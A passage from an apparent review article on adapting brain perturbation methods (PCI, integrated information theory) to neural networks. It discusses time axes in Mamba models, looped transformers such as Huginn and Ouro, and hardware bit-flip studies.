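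In a brain recording, activity that returns after a silence suggests a signal coming back from another region. Here the activity has only moved to the other number in the pair. Recording the pair's length along with its two values would distinguish these cases.

The rotation is nevertheless part of how the model computes. *Mamba-3* (2026) introduced it to help models track a changing situation. In Liang and Song's test of parity (whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones), Mamba-3 reached a scaled accuracy of 100%, while a version without rotation reached 3%. Removing rotation from trained models also hurt their ability to predict words from a long passage much more than their recall of facts. A protocol should therefore keep the rotation and choose channels that account for it.

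Some recent designs combine these behaviours. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) describes HybridMamba, whose state can contain numbers that decay individually, groups that decay together and pairs that rotate. Neighbouring channels may respond differently because their update rules differ, so an experimenter needs to record which rule each channel uses.

Other hybrids, such as Jamba, Bamba and Nemotron-H, combine Mamba layers with attention (*Mambalaya*, 2026). In such a model, a pulse to a Mamba state can alter the keys and values that attention layers above it store in the cache. The pulse's effects may then fade from the Mamba state but persist in the cache. Replacing only the Mamba state or only the cache with its counterpart from the undisturbed run, partway through the response, would show how much of the remaining response the other carries.

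### A perturbational complexity score for small agents

In one direct attempt to adapt PCI to artificial agents, the experimenter trained small networks to act in a grid world. Each episode lasted at most 32 steps. At each step, the agent saw a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and chose one of seven actions. It had to remember two cues while moving through an empty room, then report them one after the other. The agents learned by imitating a hand-written program that solved the task.

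The comparison covered a feedforward agent without memory, a recurrent agent, and an agent with a shared workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers. The workspace is based on global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when a central store of limited capacity makes it available to many specialised processes.

The procedure injected a pulse of noise into the workspace, recorded the states that followed, converted them to zeros and ones, and compressed the result. A higher PCI score meant a less compressible record. Across 20 training runs with different random seeds, the memoryless agent scored 0.84 ± 0.18, the recurrent agent 0.78 ± 0.02 and the workspace agent 0.33 ± 0.02 (± standard deviation). This order is the reverse of what one would expect if PCI rose with how much an architecture integrates information.

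The experimenter gives three possible reasons. The workspace may drive many units with the same signal, which makes their activity redundant. It may also pull disturbed states back towards a few stable patterns. Or the agents without a workspace may have scored high because the pulse pushed them into disorganised behaviour. Another experiment with the same designs supports the last possibility. The cues reached the agents only through the workspace, so the scores compare an agent that could do the task with two that were close to guessing. The workspace agent chose the right action at 91% of steps, compared with about 15% to 16% for the other two.

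Disturbances could still have a substantial effect on the agent despite its low score. In a separate test, noise at about 4% of the workspace's normal signal level reduced that agent's accuracy in reporting the cues from 100% to 75%. A disturbance can have a large effect without producing a complex response, as in the sleeping brain that responded widely but uniformly.

### What a memoryless agent can respond with

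The memoryless agent's high score is the hardest to explain, because a feedforward network computes each step from the current observation alone. A pulse of noise at step 10 can change the agent's action at that step, but nothing in the network carries the noise to step 11. If the action stays the same, the runs with and without the pulse are identical from then on, assuming the same random choices. If the action changes, the agent may end up on a different square, see a different view and compute different states. The pulse can therefore affect later steps only through the environment, much as a pulse in a language model can affect later steps through a changed word.

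An experimenter could test this by giving the disturbed agent the observations from the undisturbed run. The memoryless agent's response would then be exactly zero after the first step, while the recurrent agent could still respond through its state.

The published procedure perturbs, records, compresses and scores, but it does not subtract an undisturbed run or compare the response with activity before the pulse. The score may therefore mostly reflect the complexity of ordinary activity. An agent moving through a changing scene could produce a varied record without any pulse, whereas a workspace that holds a cue unchanged for several steps would produce repeated columns, which compress well.

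The three scores also may not measure the same thing. The stated procedure applies the pulse and records the response in the workspace, but two of the three agents have no workspace. For a recurrent agent, the natural substitute is its recurrent state, where the experimenter added noise in a later test of an agent without a workspace. A memoryless agent has no equivalent state. If the recorded channels differed in number or kind, the scores could differ for that reason alone.

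The statistics support only part of the ranking. The gap between the memoryless and recurrent agents is 0.06, about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The gap between the recurrent and workspace agents is far too large to be explained by chance. The experimenter argues that the raw score does not transfer reliably from brains to engineered agents, and does not treat the result as evidence against PCI in people.

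Stricter versions are possible in a simulation. *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025) applies the human procedure's baseline, significance test and normalisation to a simulated brain. Even then, the score may mean something different in a different setting. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) warns that versions of PCI adapted to other kinds of recording cannot be used to infer consciousness directly, though they help in studying a network's dynamics.

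### Persistence and mixing

From one step to the next, a response can persist in the units that received the pulse and spread to other units of the same recurrent state. In a plain recurrent network whose units all connect to one another, a pulse to one unit can reach every other unit in a single step. In one layer of the original Mamba, a pulse to one number in the state never reaches the layer's other state numbers while the text is fixed, because the update keeps them separate. In a matrix of that layer's states, only the row for the pulsed number would show a response.

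If the pulse goes to every number in the layer, the rows switch off at different steps because the decay rates and step sizes differ. Nothing has passed between the channels, though the resulting staircase may look like activity moving across them. An experimenter has to record several layers to see mixing in such a model.

Mixing between layers can produce a real delay. Suppose a number in an upper layer takes its input directly from one in the layer below, and both have a decay rate of 1 and a step size of 0.1. For simplicity, assume the pulse does not change the step sizes. The lower number's response to a pulse of size 1 is largest at once and then decays. The upper number accumulates what it receives, and its response peaks 10 tokens later at 0.35. With a step size of 1, the peak comes after 1 token, at 0.23. Both peaks come at time 1 in the model's continuous time. A latency of 10 tokens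 between two layers can therefore reflect the step size that the text produced, with no difference in how the layers connect.

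## Repeated passes through the same layers as time

Recurrent networks and state-space models take one step per token, while a looped transformer takes many steps on the same token before it predicts the next word. An experimenter can use these loop iterations as a time axis.

The most studied example is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two layers encode the text, a core of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more turn the final state into a prediction. With the default of 32 iterations, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The loop follows the rule

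s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})

Here s_i is the state after i iterations, R is the core and e is the encoded text. The starting state s_0 is random noise, so all the information about the text in the loop comes from e, which enters again at every iteration.

Unlike Huginn, the Ouro models of Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, loop all their layers, 24 or 48 depending on the model. The loop runs four times, and the encoded text enters only once, as the starting state. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight looped models and called Huginn's type a re-read loop and Ouro's a carry loop. The type of loop strongly affects how long a pulse lasts.

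### An axis inside a single token

*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) defines the loop iteration as the axis along which the state changes while the input and weights stay fixed. The input changes at each step along the token axis, and the weights change at each step along the layer axis.

Because the weights repeat, a neuron or attention head in the loop can serve as a channel, with a value at every iteration. A head would be less useful as a channel if it did one job in early iterations and another in later ones. Olszowiec and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where heads keep fixed roles, to 1, where they have no stable identity. The eight models scored between 0.02 and 0.44.

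An experimenter could instead ignore the loop and number Huginn's layers from 1 to 132. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured the average effect of a small change at one point on the state at another, and found some support for both views. When they measured effects on Ouro's final output, they found no sign of the loop, and the model looked like an ordinary 192-layer network. In Huginn, they measured effects on the state at the end of a nearby iteration, and the results were almost identical across iterations, with a similarity of 0.9991 out of 1.

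The two numberings can make the same activity look very different. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a loop settles, each of its layers settles at its own state. A settled Huginn would therefore appear to oscillate with a period of four steps if recorded after every layer, but would appear constant if recorded once per iteration. Subtracting a clean run removes the oscillation.

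The cache determines how a pulse gets from one token's loop to the next. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard programs store separate keys and values for each layer and each iteration. If the text is fixed, a pulse after iteration 20 can therefore reach later tokens only from their iteration 21 onwards. Geiping and colleagues also describe saving memory by keeping, for example, 16 slots and overwriting them in rotation. Iteration 21 then writes to slot 5, which later tokens read at iteration 5, so the same pulse reaches them 16 iterations earlier.

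The clean and pulsed runs also need the same random starting state and the same number of iterations. Some programs stop the loop once the prediction barely changes, and a pulse could alter when that happens.

### Why a loop that settles has short responses

Suppose each iteration shrinks the difference between two runs to 80% of its previous size. If a pulse creates a difference of 1, the difference after k iterations is 0.8^k. It halves in about three iterations and falls below 1% of its initial size after 21.

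In a loop of 32 iterations, a pulse after iteration 11 has therefore almost vanished by the end, while one after iteration 30 still reaches the output at 64%. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network becomes far more sensitive late in the loop, even though every iteration treats a difference in the same way. Recording the state at each iteration and aligning the responses to the pulse would give the same curve in both cases, except that the curve for the later pulse would end sooner.

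Huginn's training favours this kind of shrinkage. Geiping and colleagues started each loop from fresh noise and varied the number of iterations at random, with a mean of about 32. To predict well, the loop has to reach much the same state wherever it starts. A pulse in effect gives the loop a new starting point, so a loop trained this way will tend to erase the pulse's effect. When they restarted the trained model from several random states, it followed similar trajectories.

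Some of the shrinkage comes from the model's design rather than its training. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights. Most versions settled when they received the text at every iteration, but none did when they received it only once. If a trained model receives the text at every iteration, a short response is therefore weak evidence about what it has learned, unless an untrained copy responds for longer.

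They also trained small models in which they fixed the share of the state that passes directly into the next iteration. With a share of 0.25, the models stayed stable far beyond the 16 iterations used in training, but with a share of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. The team did not apply pulses, but direct carry-over at 0.25 would leave about 6% of a pulse after two iterations, while at 1 it would never remove any. The layers in the loop would also react to the pulse, which could shorten or prolong the response.

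The pulse has to go into the state s_i, not the encoded text e. The program computes e once and supplies it at every iteration, so changing e once would stimulate the network continuously.

The output of an equilibrium model is a fixed point, a state that the block maps to itself, and a program called a solver searches for it. Geiping and colleagues point out that training pushes these models directly towards a fixed point, whereas Huginn's training rewards only good predictions. If the solver can find only one fixed point, a pulse during the search does not change the final state. The number of steps its effect lasts depends on the solver, so a faster solver would shorten the response without changing the network. If there are several fixed points, a strong pulse may send the search to a different one, and the response then never ends.

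### Internal ticks with a memory

The Continuous Thought Machine, which Darlow, Regan and colleagues introduced in 2025, has an explicit internal clock. It processes each input, even a still image, over multiple ticks. Each neuron uses its own small set of weights to process the recent history of its incoming signals, and the output depends on how the activity of pairs of neurons has varied together over the ticks.

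A pulse could therefore persist in a neuron's history until enough new ticks push it out, and it can affect the pairwise record of joint activity for longer. The output might still differ from the clean run after all the neurons have returned to normal. Recording activity alone would miss this difference, so an experimenter should also record the pairwise measure.

### Settling, orbiting and drifting

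Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's state over many iterations and found three kinds of trajectory. On many tokens, the state settled at one point. On others, it followed a repeating orbit, as on the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. On a few, such as the word "wrong" in a question to the model, it drifted in one direction. The team suggests the model could use this drift to count iterations.

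The type of trajectory affects how a response ends. If the state settles, the clean and pulsed runs can return to the same state. If the state follows an orbit, the pulse may shift it ahead or behind, and the two runs can then follow the same path out of phase indefinitely. Their difference would stay large even though the pulse had changed only the timing.

Orbits and drifts are rare in practice. When Blayney and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 iterations on a set of maths problems, only about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle. With a long system prompt that Geiping's team had used for its plots of orbits, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. The figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye, but such tokens were rare at every setting they tried.

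Ouro is harder to classify. Blayney and colleagues found that the 1.4-billion-parameter version kept drifting away from any fixed point, although its steps became small. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. By that test, 10% to 19% of tokens settled in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 93% to 96% in the 2.6-billion-parameter version. But they ran only six iterations, and a slow drift can pass a test based on step size.

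This limits how far an experimenter can lengthen the axis. Huginn can run for 128 iterations without harm, but a pulse may have faded long before then. Ouro may hold a difference for longer, but its predictions get worse beyond the four iterations it trained with. In the smaller model, accuracy at predicting the next word of a prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0% by the sixth iteration.

### Disturbing a loop partway through

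Wang and Reid ran something close to a pulse experiment on the larger Ouro model. They shifted the model's state from one concept towards another and counted how often the final answer changed to fit the new concept. Each shift covered a band of layers within a loop, so it was brief on the iteration axis but not on the layer axis.

| Loops with the shift | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
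| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

The early and late shifts failed for different reasons. When a shift in loop 2 failed, the new answer had typically reached rank 7 among the candidate words by the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 by loop 4 as the later loops restored the original answer to first place. When a shift in loop 4 failed, no loop remained to undo it, but the original answer was already in first place and the new one rose only to rank 11. The percentages for the single loops are too close to show which loop is most sensitive. The changes in rank are better evidence that Ouro repairs an early disturbance.

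The repair has limits. Removing a single direction from the state in loop 2 left all 42 answers correct, but removing the ten directions that best described the state left only 6 correct. A pulse's apparent duration can therefore depend on how many directions it disturbs as well as on its strength.

Wang and Reid swapped Huginn's encoded prompt partway through the loop for one that differed in one word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap came at iteration 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one approached first place within about four. Without a swap, the answer stays readable throughout the loop, but only because the text keeps regenerating it. The result suggests that Huginn's state alone retains information for only about two iterations, although the swap stayed in place and so was not a pulse.

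Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting state at the last prompt token. Noise four times the size of the state made carry loops produce broken or unrelated text, while re-read loops withstood noise fifty times its size. This comparison has limited value because the starting state in a carry loop contains the prompt, so noise damages the input, whereas in a re-read loop it is already random, so noise only supplies another random start. The result confirms that the starting state's influence fades in re-read loops, but it does not show what a pulse at iteration 10 would do.

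*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reports how quickly a looped transformer recovers from a single perturbation. The experimenters rotate each token's state by 0.01 radians at iteration 13, let the loop run undisturbed until iteration 60, and compare it with an unperturbed run. The rotation changes neither the length nor the average of the state, so normalisation cannot remove it before the layers respond. They calculate a halving time from the distance between the two runs over iterations 13 to 20, and rotations of 0.001 and 0.1 radians give the same value. This halving time is a time constant measured in iterations, comparable to the half-life of a state-space model.

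### One model measured on two axes

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) looks in Huginn for a sign of ignition, the abrupt spread of information through the brain that global workspace theory associates with consciousness. It measures Huginn both by depth and by iteration, so it is a rare test of how much the choice of axis matters.

Rahbar replaced some of the words in each input with blanks, at six levels from none to all. At every layer, a simple classifier called a linear probe then tried to read a fact from the network's state, such as whether the sentence was grammatical. Plotting the probe's accuracy against depth gives a curve, to which Rahbar fitted an S-shaped function, the sigmoid:

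accuracy(ℓ) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ is depth, ℓ₀ is the midpoint of the rise, and β is its steepness. A high β means the fact becomes readable abruptly. For each of 12 models, Rahbar averaged β over seven tasks and the six levels of damage.

Ordinary transformers averaged 130.0 and Mamba models 68.7. Rahbar had predicted that Huginn would score highest, because its loop resembles the reverberation that the theory requires, but it scored 111.0. When Rahbar repeated the measurement over Huginn's iterations, the score was 234.8, about 2.1 times as high. Rahbar concludes that recurrence does strengthen ignition, provided that ignition is measured over iterations.

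The blanks were in the input from the start and nothing disturbed the network's state partway through, so the study measures when information becomes readable rather than how a pulse spreads. Its comparison of two axes also has serious problems.

| Huginn | "Depth" | Iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Average steepness | 111.0 | 234.8 |
| Average without capped fits | 56.8 | Not given |
| Width of the rise by the study's formula, as a share of the axis | 0.040 | 0.019 |
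| The same width in steps, if the axis has 64 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Width printed in the study | 85.0 | 1.9 |

The depth and iteration axes are largely the same. According to the study's appendix, the depth curve counts each iteration as a layer and adds the layers before and after the loop, so 32 of its 36 points are iterations. A true depth axis would cover the layers within a single iteration, but Huginn's core has only four layers, as many as the sigmoid has parameters.

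The steepness values are also too high for the recordings to resolve. The study defines the width of the 10% to 90% rise as 4.39/β. If the axis runs from 0 to 1, as in the study's plots, the rise takes between one and three steps out of 64. The study reports 32 to 64 iterations, but according to the code notes, the program saved at most 32. In that case, the rise on the iteration axis takes 0.6 of a step, and the whole transition fits between two neighbouring measurements. No fit could then distinguish a steepness of 235 from one of 300.

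The printed widths differ by a factor of about 45, but the formula gives a factor of 2.1, so no choice of unit makes them agree. The study may have averaged the widths of individual fits, letting a few very gradual curves dominate the result for depth.

Rahbar capped the steepness at 300 because some curves were almost perfect steps, and 23% of fits reached the cap. Many of those fits came from heavily damaged inputs, where a probe close to chance can produce a meaningless step. Removing the capped fits cuts Huginn's depth score roughly in half. Rahbar gives no matching figure for iterations, where the steepness averaged 299.9 on one task.

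A control with shuffled labels checks whether the method finds steep curves in noise. The 11 models other than Huginn averaged 11.8 with shuffled labels and 113.1 with real ones, which is reassuring for those models. Huginn is missing from this control because computing time ran out, but the study's main claim about recurrence depends on it.

A steep rise in probe performance early in Huginn's loop could also have a simpler explanation than ignition, because the state begins as noise and first receives the text in iteration 1. Other measurements suggest a slower process for harder tasks. In Blayney and colleagues' experiments, probes that answered school science questions from Huginn's state kept improving for about ten iterations. Wang and Reid, using a different test, found no ignition in Huginn within the range their method could read.

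The difference between transformers and Mamba holds up better, at 77.2 against 36.4 without capped fits. The tables still need correcting, because the overall Mamba average of 68.7 is lower than the averages for both Mamba models, 111.5 and 78.9. For Huginn, the study supports only the conclusion that some linguistic information becomes readable within a few steps, not that the transition is sharper by iteration than by depth. A better comparison would report widths in steps, give the number of steps on each axis, and include the shuffled-label control for both.

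### Revising one answer

A response spreads along the iteration axis when a pulse changes what the same layers compute on their next pass. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, a change in the last layer of the block reaches the first layer one iteration later and can return to the layer where it started. The change can also reach later tokens through attention, but at a single token the repeated passes all contribute to one prediction.

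The iterations do not necessarily correspond to reasoning steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results in Huginn's states during arithmetic and found little evidence of an orderly sequence. In most of the models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, 76% to 89% of generated tokens already had their final top candidate after one iteration. In Huginn, the figure was 33% after one iteration and reached 90% only after 8 to 11. A pulse may therefore change the top candidate's probability for many iterations without changing which candidate ranks first.

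Wang and Reid recorded a clear case of revision in an undisturbed run. They asked Ouro which currency a boot-shaped country used before 2002, and counted the places in its states where they could read particular concepts. The count for "Euro" peaked at 259 in the second loop and fell to 188 by the end, while the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four loops. The model answered "the Italian lira".

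## Hardware cycles and wall-clock time as time

Layers, tokens, state updates and loop iterations are all units of computation. An experimenter could instead time a network's response in seconds or in cycles of the chip's clock. This would provide the shared physical clock that the other time axes lack. But the order and speed of events on a chip depend heavily on the software that schedules its work, so the same network can give very different recordings on the same machine.

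### What the chip does during a run

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators. The weights sit in the chip's main memory, and the arithmetic circuits can hold only a small part of them at once. For each layer, the chip fetches the weights, multiplies them by the current states and stores the results, often in a small, fast memory where later results soon overwrite them. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) calls these memories scratchpads and assumes, as an approximation, that the output of each block of layers passes through one, though in practice engineers tailor the flow of data to the network and the chip.

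A memory cell is therefore an awkward recording channel because it may hold part of layer 5's output at one moment and part of layer 6's a few microseconds later. A recording from it would mix layers, tokens and even different users' requests.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes the two stages of a run. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, fills the cache and produces the first output token. In the second, decoding, it makes one forward pass for each further token.

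Neighbouring tokens are much further apart in physical time during decoding than during prefill. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each, and the chip can read 2 trillion bytes per second. Reading all the weights takes 8 milliseconds, and the chip must read them again for each output token. A pulse at one output token therefore takes at least 80 milliseconds to affect the token ten places later. During prefill, the chip can apply each weight it reads to the whole prompt, so two tokens ten places apart may change at the same moment.

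Other users' requests also affect the timing. A busy server may use batching, in which it reads the weights once and applies them to the latest tokens of, for example, 32 conversations. It may also make one conversation wait while it processes a new prompt from another.

The software that delivers the pulse also takes time. With the small model Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, Huang and colleagues measured about 780 to 840 milliseconds per prompt without their injection program and 870 to 920 with it, although the program changed the network only once per run. To time responses in milliseconds, an experimenter would have to run the same program in the clean run, but without a pulse.

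### Eighteen operations or three

Execution order alone can change the shape of a response. In the earlier example of a transformer with 4 blocks and 6 positions, a pulse after block 1 at position 3 could reach 12 states while the text stayed fixed. Suppose the chip handles one token at a time and computes one state per operation, counting the embedding as an operation. It then performs 18 operations after the pulse. With 1 for a changed state and 0 for an unchanged one, the record reads:

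111 00111 00111 00111

This looks like a rhythm, with bursts of activity separated by pauses. The period is five operations, one for the embedding and one for each of the four blocks. The pause covers the embedding and block 1, which the pulse cannot reach at later positions. A pulse after block 3 would give 1 00001 00001 00001, with the same period but shorter bursts. If each operation took a millisecond, the bursts would come 200 times a second, or 400 times a second on a chip twice as fast.

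If the chip instead processes the six tokens together as a prompt, it computes block 2 at every position, then block 3, then block 4. The same 12 states change, with the same values apart from rounding, but in three steps of four states each. The record is 111, with no pauses.

A complexity score sharpens the contrast between the two records. The 18-digit record breaks into four patterns (1, 110, 01 and one long repeating stretch), and the PCI formula gives 1.01, well above the scores of waking brains in Casali's study. The three-digit record contains only ones, so the formula gives no value. Both records are far too short for a meaningful PCI, but a longer recording would still have the rhythm, because every new token would add another burst and another pause.

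Sharing the chip can also alter the record. If the server alternated between this conversation and another of the same kind, five operations on the other conversation would follow each token, and the period would double to ten operations. An experimenter who finds a rhythm on this axis should therefore rerun the same computation in a different order and attribute the rhythm to the schedule if it changes.

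### A theory that needs a physical time scale

Some researchers nevertheless have a principled reason to prefer physical time. Integrated information theory (IIT), proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself. Its measure of integrated information, φₛ, is how much a set of units constrains its own past and future states as a whole, beyond what its parts would do separately. The calculation divides the set at its weakest point and measures the difference this makes. A set with more integrated information than any overlapping set is called a complex, and according to IIT only complexes are conscious.

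PCI has roots in this theory. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, present PCI as a successful test of IIT's prediction that consciousness requires activity that is both integrated and varied. Someone who trusts PCI for that reason cannot simply apply it to layers or tokens, because IIT concerns the physical parts of the machine and how they affect one another.

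The theory also requires a definite grain, meaning a particular unit size and update length. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists possible units for the brain, from whole regions down to atoms, and possible updates of minutes, milliseconds or microseconds. The grain that counts is the one that gives the system the most integrated information.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, show that a longer update can give a higher φₛ than a shorter one. They simulated eight units in two groups of four. The output unit of each group influences two units in the other group at the next update, and those two influence their own group's output unit at the update after that. One group therefore needs two updates to pass its state to the other. When they treated each unit and each update separately, the highest φₛ they found was 0.135. When they treated each group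 as one unit and two updates as one, it was at least 1.118.

For the human brain, they suggest an update of about 30 milliseconds, assuming the units are minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. This figure matches estimates of how far apart in time two stimuli must be for people to notice that they are not simultaneous. If it is right, faster changes matter to experience only when they alter the state of a whole unit over a whole update. PCI uses a finer time scale, and about ten of the 2.8-millisecond time steps in Rosanova and colleagues' recordings would fit into one such update.

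In principle, IIT lets the physics of the system settle the choice of time axis, but nobody can do the calculation for a large chip. Even 20 units can be divided into parts in more than 10 trillion ways, according to Nathan and Barbosa (2010) in *Network algorithmics and the emergence of information integration in cortical models*. A GPU has billions of transistors. The answer may also depend on how noisy the units are. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) reanalyses a pair of imperfect logic gates with a refined version of the measure and finds that the coarser grain scores higher than the finer one at some noise levels and lower at others.

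Some researchers object to how IIT treats time. Nathan and Barbosa criticise the early theory for assuming that all units update in lockstep. In their alternative model of cortex, a neuron acts only when a message arrives, and they calculate integration from which neurons the messages reach, without a common clock. *In search of lost time* (Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan, 2025) argues that IIT starts from the features of experience but has neglected some of the most obvious ones, such as its continuity and flow.

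### Eight updates for one simulated step

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies IIT to a small computer that simulates a target system of four units, each either on or off. The computer, whose design is described in Marshall and colleagues (2025), has 117 units. Some hold the target's current state, some hold the rules for its next state, and a multiplexer (a circuit that selects one of many inputs) combines the two. Buffers keep the result until the computer's clock lets it replace the old state. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target.

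The target and the simulation go through the same sequence of states indefinitely, but their integrated information differs greatly. The four target units form a single complex, while the computer as a whole has a φₛ of zero and breaks into 24 small complexes. When the researchers had the computer simulate a different target, the new target's causal structure differed substantially from the first's, but the computer's stayed simple and much the same. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units over longer updates did not reproduce the target's structure.

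The wiring explains the result. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a functionalist examination of IIT, notes that each transistor in a digital computer depends on only a tiny fraction of the others. In the 117-unit machine, causal influence also has to pass through a few bottlenecks, which make the machine easy to divide.

The measured response to a pulse depends on the time axis here. Suppose an experimenter flips one of the target's units and, at the start of a simulated step, flips the register that stands for it in the computer. Reading only the four state registers, once every eight updates, would show exactly the target's response. Recording all 117 units at every update would also show activity in the multiplexer, the buffers and the clock. If the flip came late in the step, after the computer had worked out the next state, the buffers could overwrite it before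 it affected the simulation. The same pulse could then produce a full response or none, depending on when it arrived within the eight updates.

Marshall and colleagues argue that enlarging this computer would not change the conclusion, because the bottlenecks would remain. The argument applies less directly to a GPU, since thousands of its circuits work in parallel. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues more broadly that a physical computer would probably break into many parts whatever software it ran, but that a silicon brain with the right causal structure could be conscious.

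An analysis of the software alone therefore leaves out the physical system that IIT applies to. In *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) used IIT to argue from the transformer's architecture that language models cannot be conscious. Many IIT researchers would reach the same conclusion about current machines, but they would base it on the chip.

### When the computation stays the same

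Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Computational functionalists add that the right computation is enough to produce a mental state. Running a language model at half speed doubles every delay in milliseconds but doesn't change the model's states or how they depend on one another. On this view, the slower run has the same mental properties, if any, as the faster one, and the difference in milliseconds between their recordings comes from the machine.

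*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the claim that silicon could have a mind. The relevant brain processes must be computable in principle, real hardware must be able to run the computation, and the simulation must preserve the organisation that mental states depend on. The dispute over physical time concerns the third assumption. Supporters of integrated information theory say that a simulation on an ordinary computer fails to preserve the physical causes and effects that matter. Functionalists reply that it can preserve everything that matters without copying those causes and effects.

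Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a demanding version of functionalism. They hold that the internal states must be real distinctions in the machine, so that disturbing one changes later states as the computation requires. Matching inputs and outputs is not enough, because a giant lookup table could do that. If a simulation meets the condition on internal states, they argue, anyone who denies that it is conscious must identify a relevant structure that it lacks. They leave open how detailed the description of that structure should be.

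Hardware experiments have a role even for a functionalist. An experimenter could flip the physical bits that store a network state and check that the network responds as its equations predict. The result depends on which states change and in what order, regardless of how many nanoseconds pass between changes.

Timing matters to a functionalist when it changes the computation. In the real-time agents that Anokin and colleagues studied, a slower network acts on older observations and may choose different actions. Similarly, a robot that takes a second to react to a falling cup interacts differently with its surroundings than one that takes a tenth of a second. A chatbot that receives the same text at either speed is unaffected, unless the person typing changes a message after a long wait.

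### Recording from a microprocessor

Physical recordings from a chip are also hard to interpret, even with complete data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand fully, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Atari game system. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

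"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes removing one transistor at a time from a chip and testing whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors belong to general circuits, such as adders, that some games needed while starting up and others did not, but someone who did not know the chip might conclude that it contained a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

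Jonas and Kording then averaged the switching of transistors within small areas of the chip, roughly as an electrode in the brain averages the activity of nearby neurons. The signals looked much like brain recordings, with rhythms that differed from area to area and a similar distribution of power across frequencies. Jonas and Kording know that these rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some closely followed the processor's clock and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

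The finding about the clock matters most for a pulse experiment. A clock signal makes circuits all over a chip switch together, which can look like widespread coordination. Subtracting a run without the pulse would remove this effect only if the two runs stayed aligned to the cycle. If the pulsed run fell one cycle behind, nearly every switching circuit could appear to respond to the pulse.

Removing a transistor permanently damages the chip, so these experiments did not measure an evoked response. They are still a useful warning because the chip was simpler than a modern GPU, the simulation gave access to every wire, and the experimenters already knew the right answer.

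### Following a flipped bit

Studies of hardware faults are much closer to a pulse experiment. A particle from space or a dip in voltage can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip, which engineers call a soft error. According to *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023), a soft error spreads along the flow of data to more operations. To study such errors, researchers flip a bit deliberately and compare the result with an undisturbed run.

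How long a bit flip lasts depends on where it happens. An error in an arithmetic circuit changes one result and is over, like a pulse. An error in a stored weight is more like a lesion, because it affects every calculation that uses the weight until the program loads a correct copy. *ReaLM* (2025) studies only arithmetic errors in language models, because error-correcting memory can correct errors in stored weights.

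The layout of the chip helps determine how far an error spreads. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) summarises earlier experiments on accelerators, which found that resilience depended on the number format, the values, the type of layer and how often the chip reused data. An accelerator saves time by keeping a number in a buffer and using it in many multiplications. If a bit flips in that buffer, all the remaining multiplications go wrong, whereas a flip inside a multiplier spoils only one product. Two chips that run the same network with different buffers can therefore respond differently to a fault in the same number.

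A single flipped bit is also a poor unit of pulse strength. In the 16-bit format FP16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives 32,768. Huang and colleagues found that certain exponent bits in this format account for the most severe corruption. A protocol should report both which bit changed and how much the stored number changed.

Their study is the most detailed so far on language models. It covers three models and 13 tasks, including reasoning, mathematics and programming, with greedy decoding so that every clean run gives the same text. The program can flip a bit in any part of the network during prefill, at the first output token or at a chosen later token. Three of the results bear on how a response develops:

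- Faults during prefill, which can corrupt the cache, and at the first output token did more harm than later ones.
- Early transformer blocks often corrected themselves after a fault.
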